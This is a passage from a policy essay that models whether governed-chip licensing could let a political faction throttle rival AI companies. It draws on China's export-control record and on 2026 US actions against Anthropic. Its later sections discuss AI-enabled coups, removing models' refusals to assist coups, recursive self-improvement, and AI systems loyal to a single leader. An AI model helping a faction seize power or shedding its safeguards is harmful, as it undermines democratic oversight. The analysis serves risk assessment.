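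It is less clear whether Chinese developers could have done it on domestic chips. CNAS's *Countering AI Chip Smuggling Has Become a National Security Priority* (2025) counted only two models developed entirely in China and trained on Chinese chips. The delivery company Meituan has since claimed to have trained a model with a trillion weights on 50,000 domestic chips, but Tech Buzz China's *The DeepSeek Leak and China's AI Hardware Claims* leaves open whether that is technically plausible. Epoch AI describes the software for Chinese chips as buggy and poorly documented, and expects developers who can get Western chips to prefer them for at least the next few years.

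### Serving customers with fewer chips

A company can train a good model with a small fraction of the compute it needs to serve hundreds of millions of people. So the chip shortage should show up more in how widely Chinese companies can sell their models than in the models' test scores.

The tenfold revenue gap between the leading Chinese and American AI firms fits this. Anthropic spent more than ten times as much on compute in 2025 as the Chinese developers MiniMax and Zhipu AI combined, according to Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026). Huawei has put off selling its AI chips abroad because it can't meet demand at home (Shilov, *Huawei shelves global AI chip rollout as China's own demand outstrips supply*, 2026).

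Revenue is an imperfect measure, because Chinese companies charge less and publish many of their best models for free. Heffernan reports that Chinese models often rank among the most used on OpenRouter, a service that passes users' requests to many models. Anyone with suitable chips can run an open-weight model, so its developer doesn't need enough hardware for all its users. A throttled American company could also publish its weights, and cloud companies around the world would run the model. The company would keep its influence but lose most of its income, and competitors could build on its work.

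Limited compute has also changed what Chinese companies try to do. Chan explained in written testimony to a House committee that scarce compute and capital, together with Beijing's priorities, have pushed the industry towards efficient models and putting AI into ordinary products. This strategy might work better for a country than for a company that sells access to the best models.

### Did the controls work?

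Critics of the controls can point out that Chinese models are only months behind after four years. *Fighting Hubris in AI Strategy* (Goujon, Reynolds and colleagues, 2026) rates China as level with the G7 countries and their partners in AI models, even though those countries dominate in chips and cloud computing. The controls have also helped Chinese chipmakers by removing their strongest competitor. Analysts at the research firm Bernstein expect Nvidia's share of the Chinese market for AI graphics chips to fall from 66% in 2024 to about 8% in the coming years, Tom's Hardware reports. American restrictions and Beijing's pressure to buy domestic chips both contributed to the decline.

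Supporters argue that the controls take time to work. The Council on Foreign Relations expects China's shortage of compute to worsen because demand is growing much faster than Huawei can raise production. Anthropic says smuggling, rental and distillation have kept Chinese developers close, and thinks that stopping them could secure an American lead of 12 to 24 months. Anthropic competes with these companies and would benefit from tighter rules. But Martin Lau, the president of the Chinese company Tencent, also said the November rule on remote access "sets everyone back in China", according to The Indian Express.

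If the supporters are right, the lag in ability should grow as stockpiles run out and developers lose access to foreign data centres. It hasn't clearly done so yet. The compute gap is large and likely to widen, but the lag has moved between four and 14 months without a clear trend, and the rule on remote access is only a few weeks old. There is also no way to know how many chips Chinese companies would have bought, or how far behind they would have been, without the controls.

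The controls have clearly made compute scarcer and more expensive in China, and they probably account for a few months of its lag in ability. Supporters' prediction of a future shortage there is plausible, because the production figures behind it would have to be badly wrong for China to escape one. Even if the supporters are right, a faction would be discouraged to find that after four years China, which had many ways round the rules, still had models good enough for most purposes.

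### Why a domestic rival would be easier to throttle

Most of China's compute came from sources that a domestic rival would find harder to use. The table also includes ChinaTalk's estimate of the chips that Chinese companies rent abroad. That figure dates from November 2026 and the others from the end of 2025, so the proportions are approximate.

| Source of China's AI compute | Million H100e | What a throttled American company could do |
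|---|---|---|
| Legal imports and Chinese chips | 1.2 | Buy governed chips, which the faction could stop |
| Smuggled chips | 0.66 (range 0.29 to 1.6) | Buy ungoverned chips illegally, within reach of the police |
| Chips rented abroad | 1.2 | Rent abroad, if the owner is willing to risk it |

About 60% of this compute was smuggled or rented. A rival that lost both sources would have been left with the compute in the first row, much of which came from Huawei. China built its own chip industry with years of government support and a huge home market. Among AI companies, Google comes closest to having its own chip industry, but it still depends on Broadcom and TSMC. No other AI company could design and manufacture a replacement for Nvidia's chips before the faction had won or lost.

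Smuggling worked well partly because China's government tolerated it. Selling export-controlled chips isn't illegal in China, so dealers could advertise them online, and the Wall Street Journal found more than 70 distributors in 2024. A broker who called himself William arranged an order for 2,400 H100s, worth $120 million, and it was so large that Nvidia insisted on inspecting the installation. Epoch AI still includes the order in its table of diverted chips, which leaves out attempts it knows failed. An American company hiding chips from its own government would have to worry that the police, its landlord or its electricity supplier would find out.

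Small users would have a better chance of getting restricted chips. Between July 2025 and January 2026, Chinese universities and research institutions bought at least 56 restricted Nvidia chips for about $1.7 million from suppliers that had bundled them into larger contracts (C4ADS 2026). That many chips would be plenty for a newspaper or a campaign office, and inspectors might never notice them.

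The biggest difference is that export controls stop only new shipments. American officials cannot switch off an H100 already running in Shenzhen. If every smuggled chip had needed its licence renewed every three months, all of them would have stopped within three months, and China's domestic compute would have fallen from about 1.9 million H100e to 1.2 million. The H20s it had imported legally could have stopped too, leaving about a million H100e. Chinese developers would still have had Huawei's chips, while most American developers would have had only their legacy chips.

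Throttling could also strengthen the faction's allies directly. The Institute for Progress estimates that each H200 made for China deprives American buyers of about 1.7 times that chip's computing performance, because it uses up scarce memory that would otherwise go into newer and faster chips. Refusing chips to one buyer therefore leaves more for others. If the faction disabled chips in a rival's own data centre, they would stand idle. But OpenAI and Anthropic rent most of their chips, so their cloud companies could lease the same machines to a favoured competitor as soon as the faction approved the licences.

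China can also retaliate. Its Ministry of Commerce promised countermeasures after the November rule, according to The Vanguard USA's *Nvidia Stops Shipping Licensed H200 Chips to China* (2026), and Goujon and colleagues note that China dominates the supply of critical raw materials. A newspaper or an AI company has nothing comparable to threaten the faction with.

### Why a domestic rival would be harder to throttle

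An American company would have other defences. It could ask a judge to order its licences renewed, fund the faction's opponents at the next election, and tell its millions of users why their service had stopped. Courts usually defer to the government on foreign trade and national security, and members of Congress from both parties have supported restricting China. Few judges or legislators would be as accommodating toward an agency that had just shut down OpenAI.

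Suppliers would also object. Nvidia lobbied for months to sell the H200 to China and won, even though China's purchases were a small part of its business. Most of its sales are to American buyers, so losing a large one would hurt it far more than losing China. But Nvidia has also given in to political pressure. It stopped shipping H200s while the US government still allowed the sales and lawmakers from both parties were criticising them. A chipmaker might resist a faction that threatened its revenue but give in if the faction threatened its executives.

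The officials who issue licences might refuse to help a faction, but the record on this is mixed. When the Bureau of Industry and Security announced the remote-access rule, it took the unusual step of stating that the Treasury and the National Security Council had written the rule and directed the bureau to issue it (BIS 2026). Lawyers at WilmerHale read this as a sign that agencies had disagreed about whether to issue the rule at all. The disagreement may have delayed the rule, but it didn't stop more powerful parts of the government from writing it and having the bureau publish it.

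Staff are harder to control. American prosecutors accuse several employees of the server maker Supermicro of diverting $2.5 billion of Nvidia chips to a company that sent them on to China. If the charges are true, they broke the law to supply a foreign rival for money. Many engineers at chipmakers, cloud companies and government agencies have friends or former colleagues at the AI companies that a faction would target, and some would take a similar risk out of loyalty. Under chip rules, they wouldn't need to move any hardware. Someone with access to the signing system could renew a rival's licences, and the chips would keep running until the faction found out and changed the keys.

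## How large would the faction's lead be, and would it be decisive?

Suppose that no insider renews the rival's licences and its chips stop as the faction intends. The faction's lead then depends on how much compute the rival has left. A short formula combines the quantities from the earlier sections:

remaining compute = (legacy share + governed share still running + foreign access) × relative efficiency

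The terms in brackets are fractions of the compute the rival would have had without the cut-off. Relative efficiency is 1 if the two sides' algorithms are equally good, and 2 if the rival's algorithms need only half as many operations for the same result.

Suppose two blocs of AI companies have equal compute and the same algorithms, and one bloc is allied with the faction. The stock of chips grows 2.5-fold a year, and the rival bloc can rent the equivalent of 10% of its normal compute abroad. If the faction cuts off all of the rival's governed chips two years after the rules begin, the rival still has its legacy chips (16% of its normal compute) and its foreign chips (10%). The faction's bloc then has about 3.8 times as much compute (1/0.26).

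The compute used in leading training runs has grown about fivefold a year, and algorithms have become about three times as efficient each year, so effective training compute has grown about 15-fold a year. At that rate, a lead of x to 1 is worth 12 × ln x / ln 15 months of progress.

| When the faction strikes | Rival's remaining compute | Faction's lead | Lead in months | Lead after a further year | Lead in months after a further year |
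|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 year after the rules begin | 50% | 2.0 to 1 | 3 | 5.0 to 1 | 7 |
| 2 years | 26% | 3.8 to 1 | 6 | 9.6 to 1 | 10 |
| 3 years | 16% | 6.1 to 1 | 8 | 15 to 1 | 12 |

The last two columns assume that the rival's compute, including what it rents abroad, stays constant while the faction's grows 2.5-fold. If the rival's foreign chips grew at the same rate, the lead in the bottom row would be about 9 months instead of 12. All these figures are illustrations, because every input is an assumption.

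The lead would also take time to appear. On the day of the strike the two sides have equally good models, and the rival keeps the ones it has already trained. Being six months behind means having only what the faction had six months earlier, so the cut-off must last at least six months to produce that gap. With its chips frozen, the rival would miss the 2.5-fold yearly growth in hardware, and its effective training compute would grow sixfold a year instead of 15-fold. Starting from 26% of its old level, it would need about nine months to recover. Until then it could train a better model than the one it had only by taking chips away from other work.

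The 15-fold rate is doubtful because it assumes that training runs grow fivefold a year while the stock of chips grows 2.5-fold. That can last only as long as developers keep increasing the share of their chips that they use for the biggest run. If training compute grew no faster than the stock of chips, effective compute would grow 7.5-fold a year, and the leads in the fourth column would be 4, 8 and 11 months. The gap in ability would be the same, but the faction would need longer to open it.

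The lead can also be measured in capability instead of time. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) uses Epoch AI's data to estimate that a model gains about 6.5 points on the Epoch Capabilities Index each time its training compute grows by a factor of e (about 2.7). At that rate, a lead of 3.8 to 1 is worth about 9 points, a little over half the distance between Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet, released in February 2025, and Claude Opus 4.8, from 2026. Users would notice such a gap, but people already did a great deal with Claude 3.7 Sonnet.

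### Changing the assumptions

The next table starts from a strike two years after the rules begin and changes one assumption at a time.

| Assumption | Faction's lead | Lead in months |
|---|---|---|
| Original case | 3.8 to 1 | 6 |
| Stock grows 1.7-fold a year | 2.2 to 1 | 4 |
| Hyperscalers' legacy chips also come under the rules | 6.8 to 1 | 9 |
| No foreign access | 6.3 to 1 | 8 |
| Foreign access worth 30% | 2.2 to 1 | 3 |
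| Half of the rival's governed chips keep running | 1.5 to 1 | 2 |
| Rival's algorithms twice as efficient | 1.9 to 1 | 3 |
| Rival's algorithms half as efficient | 7.7 to 1 | 9 |
| Faction's bloc takes over the chips it stops | 7.1 to 1 | 9 |

The faction's lead depends most on whether the cut-off is complete. If courts, exemptions or friendly officials kept half the governed chips running, the lead would shrink to less than two months. This is a reason to worry more about who can sign a licence than about how many old chips are left.

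Foreign access of 10% is a reasonable assumption for one company but a high one for half a country's AI industry. The earlier estimate of 0.2 to 0.9 million H100e available to rent abroad is 1% to 5% of half the projected American stock at the end of 2026. A large bloc would therefore be closer to the row that assumes no foreign access.

A rival with much better algorithms could erase the faction's lead. It would be slightly ahead even with 26% of the faction's compute if it had the roughly fivefold advantage in training efficiency that GPT-5 had over Grok 4. But it would struggle to keep that efficiency advantage without chips for experiments.

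Combining the assumptions widens the range. If the stock grew 1.7-fold, foreign access were worth 30% and half the governed chips kept running, the faction would have almost no lead. If the hyperscalers' old chips came under the rules, the rival had no foreign access and the faction's bloc took over everything that stopped, the lead would be about 42 to 1, or 17 months. The faction would need to keep the cut-off in place for at least that long to get the full benefit.

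Real blocs would also be unequal. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) separates the AI labs inside Google and Meta from their parent companies. At the end of 2025, Google DeepMind was using about 1.58 million H100e and Meta Superintelligence Labs 1.00 million, compared with 1.74 million for OpenAI, 1.19 million for Anthropic and 0.62 million for xAI. The ranges for OpenAI and DeepMind overlap, so the order at the top is uncertain. If these proportions held and the faction's only ally were the smallest of the five, cutting off the largest lab two years after the rules began would give that ally a lead of 1.4 to 1 over it. The faction would also have to cut off the other three to stop one of them from taking the lead.

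A company that uses much of its compute for other purposes could also move it to its AI lab in an emergency. Google rents out much of its compute or uses it for other products, as Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users* (2026) explains, so DeepMind used less than a third of the roughly 5 million H100e that Google owned. If a cut-off left Google with 26% of its chips, or 1.3 million H100e, it could preserve about 80% of DeepMind's normal compute by giving the lab all of them, though its cloud customers would have none. A faction allied with such a company could likewise triple the lab's compute without taking anyone else's chips.

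### What the lead would mean for different rivals

An AI company needs chips for both research and customers. OpenAI divided its compute about evenly between the two in 2025 and served roughly a billion users, according to Epoch AI. If a company in that position lost 74% of its compute, stopped serving customers and put everything it had left into research, it would have about half as much research compute as before. The faction's research lead would then be 1.9 to 1 instead of 3.8 to 1, but the company would have almost no revenue.

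The company could probably train one more competitive model. In 2024 OpenAI used only about 10% of its research compute for final training runs and most of the rest for experiments, according to an Epoch AI estimate that Cunningham and colleagues cite. Even a company with a quarter of its chips could do a full-size run if it gave up most of its other work. The shortage would hurt the model after that, because researchers would have had few chips for the experiments needed to improve it. Investors and employees might leave long before then.

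Customers might still be able to use OpenAI's models elsewhere. Microsoft runs them on its own cloud service, and Epoch AI estimates that counting the chips Microsoft uses for this would increase OpenAI's total by about 25%, or 50% at most. To keep OpenAI's models off the market, the faction would also have to restrict Microsoft.

The faction's larger fleet would matter to a newspaper or a party only where they compete directly, as in persuasion or hacking. Other work takes few chips. Suppose that 200 journalists each use 100,000 tokens in an eight-hour day, which is a lot of text. Together they need about 700 tokens a second. At half its theoretical speed, the gaming card described earlier generates about 33 tokens a second with a 30-billion-weight model, so about 21 cards would be enough.

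A state government would need more computing power, but still little by industry standards. If 100,000 employees used AI at the same rate, the state would need about 10,000 gaming cards or 3,500 H100e, about 0.025% of the American stock at the end of 2025. A large state could afford these if it bought them in advance. However, many offices would use AI through software in a commercial cloud, and moving tax or emergency systems to the state's own machines could take many months. Even if state police guarded a data centre against federal agents, they could not renew its licences.

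The faction would have different reasons to restrict the security services, because a military unit that opposes it is dangerous even without AI. Cutting off the unit's data centre might deprive it of intelligence analysis, but its soldiers would still have their weapons and orders. That could change if armed forces depended on autonomous systems with governed chips inside. Aarne and Petrie note that if a country's military is largely AI-based, whoever controls those systems controls the country in practice. They suggest that hardware guarantees could protect democratic, civilian control, for example by enforcing the proper chain of command. But a faction that controlled the chips could use them to disable the autonomous systems of every unit that refused its orders.

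### How long the cut-off could last

If the expiry dates of the rival's licences are spread evenly, some come up for renewal every day, so the rival would learn of the strike on the first day, when its operators were refused renewals. It could sue while most of its chips were still running. If a court ordered the licences renewed after two weeks, about a sixth of the chips would have stopped under three-month licences, and nearly half under one-month licences. The faction could reduce this risk by shortening the renewal interval beforehand, but an unexplained change to every licence in the country would itself warn the rival.

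A less obvious cut-off would last longer. The faction might leave existing chips alone and delay approvals for large training runs, citing a safety review. A company could not easily prove that a two-month delay was political, and the faction would gain up to two months on the company. Repeated delays could add up to a substantial lead, though the company would keep its revenue and research staff in the meantime.

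A court would also depend on the officials who hold the signing key, unless it could sign renewals itself. Those officials might appeal, claim technical problems or refuse. If they refused, the dispute about chips would become an open constitutional crisis, and the outcome would depend on whether the police, the army and the rest of the government obeyed the court. The faction's computing power would have little influence on that in the first few weeks, since its models would barely have pulled ahead.

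Aarne and Petrie discuss a similar problem between states, in which one side breaks an agreement. If inspectors can spot the violation almost at once, the violator gains a decisive advantage only by achieving its aim extremely quickly, perhaps within hours. Aarne and Petrie do not find this particularly plausible at present, but they assume that the other side can respond by breaking the agreement too. A domestic rival would notice just as quickly but could not respond in kind, because only the faction can sign licences. The rival would have to rely on courts, voters and strikes, which are slower.

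The strike would also damage the economy that the faction wants to control. Epoch AI expected AI investment to approach 3% of American GDP in 2026, and the hyperscalers were already spending most of their operating profits on it. Replacing half of the AI chips that America is projected to have at the end of 2026 would cost about $320 billion at the 2025 price of Nvidia's B300. Stopping that many chips would hurt the cloud companies that own them, the lenders that financed them and the businesses that rely on the models. The leading AI developers use less than half of the world's AI compute, so many of the businesses affected would have no part in the faction's dispute.

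The faction could limit the damage by letting its allies lease the idle chips, which would also increase its lead. But companies that had just watched a competitor lose its data centres overnight would hesitate to buy more governed chips, even if they supported the faction. The long leads in the first table depend on the faction's own stock continuing to grow 2.5-fold a year. If investment stopped and nobody's stock grew, a lead of 3.8 to 1 would not widen. Ordinary local opposition can already stop construction. Cunningham and colleagues cite *The Economist*'s count of at least 20 American data-centre projects cancelled because of it in the first three months of 2026.

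Whether a faction would accept these drawbacks depends on what it expects to lose by doing nothing. In Aarne and Petrie's simple model of a race between two states, keeping the status quo is worth 1, winning is worth 1.5, and defeat or catastrophe is worth 0. With a 10% risk of catastrophe, breaking the agreement is worthwhile only if the chance of winning exceeds 1/(1.5 × 0.9), or 74%. Without that risk, a faction at home with the same values would need about a 67% chance of success. If it expected to lose the next election, and so valued its present position at 0.5, a 33% chance would be enough. A faction facing prison might accept much worse odds. These values are guesses, but they show why a desperate government might be tempted to use a modest lead that a secure one would ignore.

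### If AI research speeds itself up

The best argument that a few months could be enough is that AI systems may soon do much of the work of improving AI. Whoever had the better models would then have better AI researchers, so a small lead could grow by itself. A faction that cut off its rivals' access to chips at the right moment might not need to hold them back for long.

Cunningham and colleagues model when such a process would sustain itself. In their model, better algorithms make AI systems more capable, which adds to research effort, and more research effort produces better algorithms. Each step has an elasticity, the percentage change in the result when its cause rises by 1%. If the product of the three elasticities is greater than 1, progress speeds up even with no additional people or chips.

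They estimate two of the elasticities from past data. Algorithmic efficiency and research effort have both grown about threefold a year, so a 1% increase in effort has raised efficiency by about 1%. A 1% increase in efficiency raises capability by about 6.5%, where capability is measured as the exponential of the Capabilities Index. The product of the elasticities therefore exceeds 1 only if each additional point on the index raises research effort by more than about 15% (1/6.5).

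The evidence suggests the actual figure is lower. In a survey published with the model Claude Mythos Preview in 2026, Anthropic's staff estimated that Claude made them about four times as productive. Cunningham and colleagues spread that gain over the 16 index points between Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Claude Opus 4.8, which gives ln 4/16, or about 9% a point. The product of the elasticities is then about 0.56. A product of 1 would have required a nearly 12-fold gain over the same span.

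Even 9% is probably too high. Cunningham and colleagues think the staff overestimated their gains, and research that also depends on chips doesn't speed up as much as the engineers do. In a survey by METR, a nonprofit that measures AI abilities, technical workers reported gains of 1.4- to 2-fold. The calculation also averages over the whole period, while the effect of each new model seems to be growing.

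The companies' own measurements point the same way. Anthropic reports that its engineers merged about eight times as much code per person per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024. In its tests of research decisions, Claude models from 2025 did better than the human researcher about half the time, and Mythos Preview did so 64% of the time in April 2026. OpenAI reported in July 2026 that the share of its research compute used for internal coding by AI had grown 100-fold in six months. These increases are large, but code and compute are inputs to research. If OpenAI is putting far more effort into research and its algorithms are not improving faster, each unit of effort is achieving less. Both companies also sell the models they are measuring, so they benefit from favorable results.

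A loop below the threshold would still enlarge the faction's lead. With a product of 0.56, a 1% advantage produces a further 0.56%, then 0.31%, and so on, for a total of about 2.3%. In the original case, this would eventually turn a six-month lead into one of about 14 months. That would take several generations of models, and so years of uninterrupted throttling, and the rival could reduce the gain by copying the faction's methods. Above the threshold, the total has no limit, and the lead would keep growing even if the faction restored the rival's chips.

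Forecasters take this possibility seriously but don't expect it soon. In a 2025 METR study, the median expert saw a 20% chance that the growth rate of effective compute would triple by 2029, and the median superforecaster (someone with an excellent record in forecasting contests) saw an 8% chance. Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, estimated a 60% chance that an AI system able to build its own successor would exist by the end of 2028. If the faction's progress tripled in speed, a rival that stood still for three months would fall behind by nine months of progress at the present pace, so an ordinary lawsuit could succeed but come too late.

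If researchers need large experiments to find better algorithms, as much of the evidence suggests, a shortage of compute would limit self-improvement everywhere, including in the faction's own laboratories. But it would also make throttling more effective, because a rival's AI researchers, however clever, would be of little use without chips to test their ideas.

Cunningham and colleagues give an extreme example in which capability equals min(A, T) × T, where A is the quality of the algorithms and T is training compute. Better algorithms help only until A reaches T. After that, capability equals T², so a 3.8-to-1 lead in chips becomes a capability lead of about 15 to 1. The faction's progress would also stop if its stock of chips stopped growing, so the economic damage from the strike would matter more.

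Faster research might not produce the abilities a faction wants. Cunningham and colleagues distinguish narrow capabilities, such as optimising code, from broad ones that matter across the economy. They think narrow ones are more likely to accelerate first because a computer can check the results quickly. A computer can quickly test a suspected software flaw, for example, but nobody can run thousands of experiments on how a general will react to an ultimatum. A faction might therefore gain a large advantage in hacking long before it gained one in political strategy.

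### Models, operators and force

A faction that stopped a rival's chips would still need a model of its own, which would require having an AI company on its side or enough control over one to use its best systems without the usual restrictions. *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), a report from Forethought, a research group that studies the transition to advanced AI, recommends that companies train their models to refuse to help with coups and keep records of how insiders use them. A faction inside an AI company might be able to remove those safeguards itself, but one inside the government would have to persuade the company's engineers to do it, or replace them.

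Throttling also usually wouldn't give the faction abilities that nobody else has. Forethought's researchers argue that if everyone had access to advanced AI, groups could still keep one another in check, and that the danger comes when a few people have abilities nobody else can match. They estimate that by 2030 an AI company might run millions or even billions of copies of a system as capable as a human expert. If the faction's company could run 100 million copies, a rival with 26% of its compute could still run 26 million. If the rival's model were of similar quality, those copies would be plenty to study the faction's plans, defend networks and prepare lawsuits. But after a few months of rapid progress, the two models might no longer be similar in quality.

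The faction would also need people to run its systems and act on the output by signing orders, refusing renewals and moving customers. Any of them could resign or talk to a journalist. Forethought's researchers expect AI to weaken this protection by replacing staff who might refuse, and they worry most about systems loyal to a single leader. But they describe AI far more advanced than the systems of 2025 and already installed throughout the government and the armed forces, and a six-month lead would not give the faction enough time to install it.

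Finally, the faction would need force. According to Forethought, a few battalions have historically been enough for a coup when the plotters could keep other units from intervening. Such coups are rare in established democracies because soldiers are loyal to democratic institutions and expect one another to be. A better AI model could help the faction forge messages or break into military networks to make its victory look inevitable. But the faction would still have to convince officers who could check with one another by telephone and would already have heard that the government had switched off its opponents' computers.

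## What could the same faction do without any rules on chips?

A faction that controlled the US government could badly hurt an AI company without waiting for governed chips to become common, because American officials already have the legal powers to do so. In 2026 they used several of these powers on the industry. Elected officials made these decisions and companies could challenge them in court, so the cases show what the powers can do but aren't evidence of a takeover. Chip rules add to the danger only if they would let a faction do something it can't already do.

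### Pressing the owners of the chips

Epoch AI found that five American companies own 71% of the world's AI compute. To cut off OpenAI's compute, officials would need to win over the companies it rents from, mainly Microsoft, Oracle and CoreWeave, and to cut off Anthropic's they would need Amazon and Google. A cloud company can close one customer's account within hours without disrupting its other customers.

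The executives would have to agree, and agreeing would lose them a lot of money. Amazon and Google have invested heavily in Anthropic, and Microsoft in OpenAI. The faction would have to threaten them with something worse, such as a criminal investigation or the loss of federal contracts.

A rival that could prove such a threat would have a good case. In 2024 the Supreme Court heard a complaint that a New York regulator had pressed insurers to drop the National Rifle Association, and rejected the argument that pressure on business relationships falls outside the First Amendment. But the threat would be hard to prove, because it would be made in private and neither the official nor the cloud company would want to admit it.

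### The Pentagon's ban on Anthropic

In 2026 the government publicly made a threat of this kind. The Defense Department, which the Trump administration calls the Department of War, had asked Anthropic to drop all its limits on military use of its Claude models. Anthropic dropped most of them but still refused to allow mass surveillance of Americans or lethal autonomous warfare. *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), from the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, sets out the undisputed facts of what happened next.

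On 24 February Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth gave Anthropic three days to accept "all lawful uses". On 27 February President Trump posted an order for every federal agency to stop using the company's products. About an hour later Hegseth posted that no contractor, supplier or partner of the military could do business with Anthropic.

Amazon and Google both sell cloud services to the military. Taken literally, Hegseth's post would have forced them to choose between the Pentagon and Anthropic, and Anthropic could have lost nearly all its chips. But the law he cited a few days later only lets the secretary keep a supplier out of certain national security systems. The Justice Department then told the court that contractors could keep using Claude for other work, according to *Developments in Anthropic Challenges to Department of War Supply Chain Risk "Designation"*.

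The damage Judge Rita Lin listed in her ruling was commercial. More than a hundred business customers asked Anthropic about the risks of dealing with it, and the company feared losing several billion dollars of revenue in 2026. She listed no loss of computing power. In April, Anthropic announced Mythos, a new model that parts of the government soon wanted to use.

On the day of the posts, four days before the formal finding that Anthropic was a supply-chain risk, the agency that runs federal purchasing suspended Anthropic's models and the federal personnel office blocked access to Claude. Within about a week, the Treasury, the Department of Veterans Affairs and several other agencies had done much the same. This is a reason to doubt that civil servants would refuse a faction's orders, although it is much easier to stop using a supplier's chatbot than to help shut down a political opponent.

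### What the courts did

Anthropic sued on 9 March, and Lin suspended the measures 17 days later. On 27 August she ruled that the government had unlawfully retaliated against the company for its public criticism and denied it a fair process. She wrote that "the empty invocation of national security is not a blank check" (quoted in Axios, *Judge blocks Pentagon's Anthropic blacklist*, 2026).

Anthropic lost a parallel challenge to a second ban, which the department had imposed under a different law, the Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act. On 8 April the federal appeals court for the District of Columbia refused to suspend this ban while it considered the case. It described the threat to Anthropic as a "relatively contained risk of financial harm to a single private company", according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*.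 The court upheld the ban on 25 September. Anthropic asked the full court to rehear the case, and the request was still pending in November.

The law in the California case concerns the risk that an "adversary" might sabotage a system, while the law in the Washington case covers "any person" who might manipulate it, as Mondaq's *D.C. Circuit Upholds Exclusion Of Anthropic From DOW Supply Chain Under FASCSA* explains. The Washington court called the department's failure to follow mandatory procedures a harmless error. According to Steptoe's *D.C. Circuit Clarifies Scope Of Department Of War's Exclusion Authority Under FASCSA* (2026), the court asked only whether Hegseth's judgment was reasonable, and held that judges should resolve ambiguities in the government's favour when national security is at stake. One of the three judges dissented, arguing that the law in the Washington case also required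 malicious intent.

The courts disagreed about the government's motive. Lin found that it was punishing Anthropic for speaking out. The Washington court blamed failed contract talks, according to Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026). The law firm asks whether a cloud company that threatened to cut off the government over unpaid bills would now count as a supply-chain risk. National Law Review's *D.C. Circuit Upholds Anthropic FASCSA Designation* notes that the government could use the law against domestic suppliers whose restrictions get in its way. A faction could therefore threaten cloud companies with the same ban if they refused to help.

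Much of the evidence against the government came from its own statements. Lin relied on the two social media posts and on a Pentagon memo criticizing Anthropic's "increasingly hostile manner through the press". A more careful faction would say nothing in public, cite a technical concern, and choose the law whose cases go to the more deferential court.

### An export order against two models

On 12 June 2026, Anthropic received an export-control order that barred all foreign nationals from its two newest models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5. The order covered foreigners living in the United States, including Anthropic's own employees. The company switched both models off for everyone that day to make sure it complied, according to its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026).

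A US official confirmed that the Commerce Department had sent the letter, according to Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Shuts Down Mythos Access After Sweeping US Order* (2026). Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* calls it the first known use of export controls against a particular frontier model.

Anthropic says the letter gave no details of the security concern. The company understood that officials were worried about a way to get round Fable 5's safeguards, a problem it considered minor. This is Anthropic's account, and officials may have had evidence they did not share. According to McCann (2026), in *Anthropic Restores Fable 5 and Mythos*, the suspension lasted 19 days and affected customers around the world, and access returned with new safeguards.

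The order would appeal to a faction because it took one letter and the company did the work, so no official had to touch a computer. It also took effect much faster than letting a rival's chip licences lapse would. Even if a court had moved as quickly as Lin did in March, it would have suspended the order on 29 June, two days before access returned.

A company would also have fewer grounds to challenge the order. The 2018 law behind the export controls exempts most decisions made under it from the Administrative Procedure Act, which companies normally use to challenge federal agencies. The company would have to argue that the order was unconstitutional or went beyond what the 2018 law allows.

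The order did not block any chips, though. Anthropic could still train models and sell its older ones, including Claude Opus 4.8. A faction could send such a letter after every launch to keep a rival from earning money on its best models, but the rival could still use them internally, at least with its American staff.

### Compulsory orders and sanctions

Hegseth had also threatened to use the Defense Production Act to make Anthropic supply Claude without its restrictions. The 1950 law lets the president make companies put government orders ahead of other customers' orders. Hegseth did not carry out the threat, so no court has ruled on whether the law allows such a use. Lin pointed out that using the law would have treated Anthropic as essential to national security in the same week that the government called it a danger.

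This power might let the faction obtain a rival's best model through a production order, whereas a chip licence can only stop the rival's computers. The faction could also order Microsoft or Amazon to reserve its chips for the government, which would push out whoever was renting them. Those customers could not claim damages from their cloud company, because the law protects companies that break other contracts to obey such an order.

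The faction would still need engineers to remove a model's restrictions and run it. Training the restrictions out could take weeks, and the engineers could delay the work or resign. Courts can also act quickly in a clear case. In 1952 the Supreme Court took less than two months to strike down President Truman's seizure of the steel mills, though he had not relied on the Defense Production Act.

Sanctions would hurt more. The International Emergency Economic Powers Act lets the president declare an emergency over a foreign threat and freeze property in which any foreigner has an interest. Once the Treasury freezes a company's assets, the company's banks, cloud suppliers and customers must stop dealing with it. In December 2001 the Treasury froze the assets of Global Relief Foundation, an Islamic charity in Illinois, while still investigating the charity, and a federal appeals court upheld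 the freeze the following year.

An AI company with a minority shareholder from the Gulf has a much weaker foreign connection than the charity, whose money was meant for people abroad, so a freeze would probably be harder to justify. In 2020 federal judges blocked the first Trump administration from using this law against TikTok, partly because the law protects the exchange of information. A freeze on a leading AI company would probably be challenged in court the next day, but the company might struggle to pay its staff while it waited for a ruling.

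### Electricity

On 3 August 2026 Governor Greg Abbott of Texas ordered the state's utility regulator and grid operator to audit every data centre waiting for a grid connection. No project could move forward until they had finished, according to the Office of the Texas Governor's *Governor Abbott Directs Comprehensive Data Center Audit* (2026). Foley & Lardner's *Governor Abbott Pauses Texas Data Center Interconnections* (2026) describes the effect as an immediate pause on approvals.

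The grid operator was considering requests for 474 gigawatts, about 90% of it (427 gigawatts) for data centres. Using the earlier figures for Nvidia's B300, that would power about 380 million H100e, seven times the projected world stock at the end of 2026. Developers will never build many of these projects, and the strain on the grid, which the governor gave as his reason, is a real problem. There is no evidence that he was targeting a particular company.

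A faction that wanted to target a rival could start with the same kind of order. The audit covers each project's ownership and controlling interests, so the state would know who owned each site. The faction could approve its friends' projects first and ask its rivals for more paperwork. Delays are normal in this business, so a rival would struggle to prove that its own delay was political.

A pause affects only future growth, so a rival's existing chips would keep running. The rival would still fall behind its competitors, like the developer with the frozen fleet in the earlier example, but it could build in another state or generate its own electricity.

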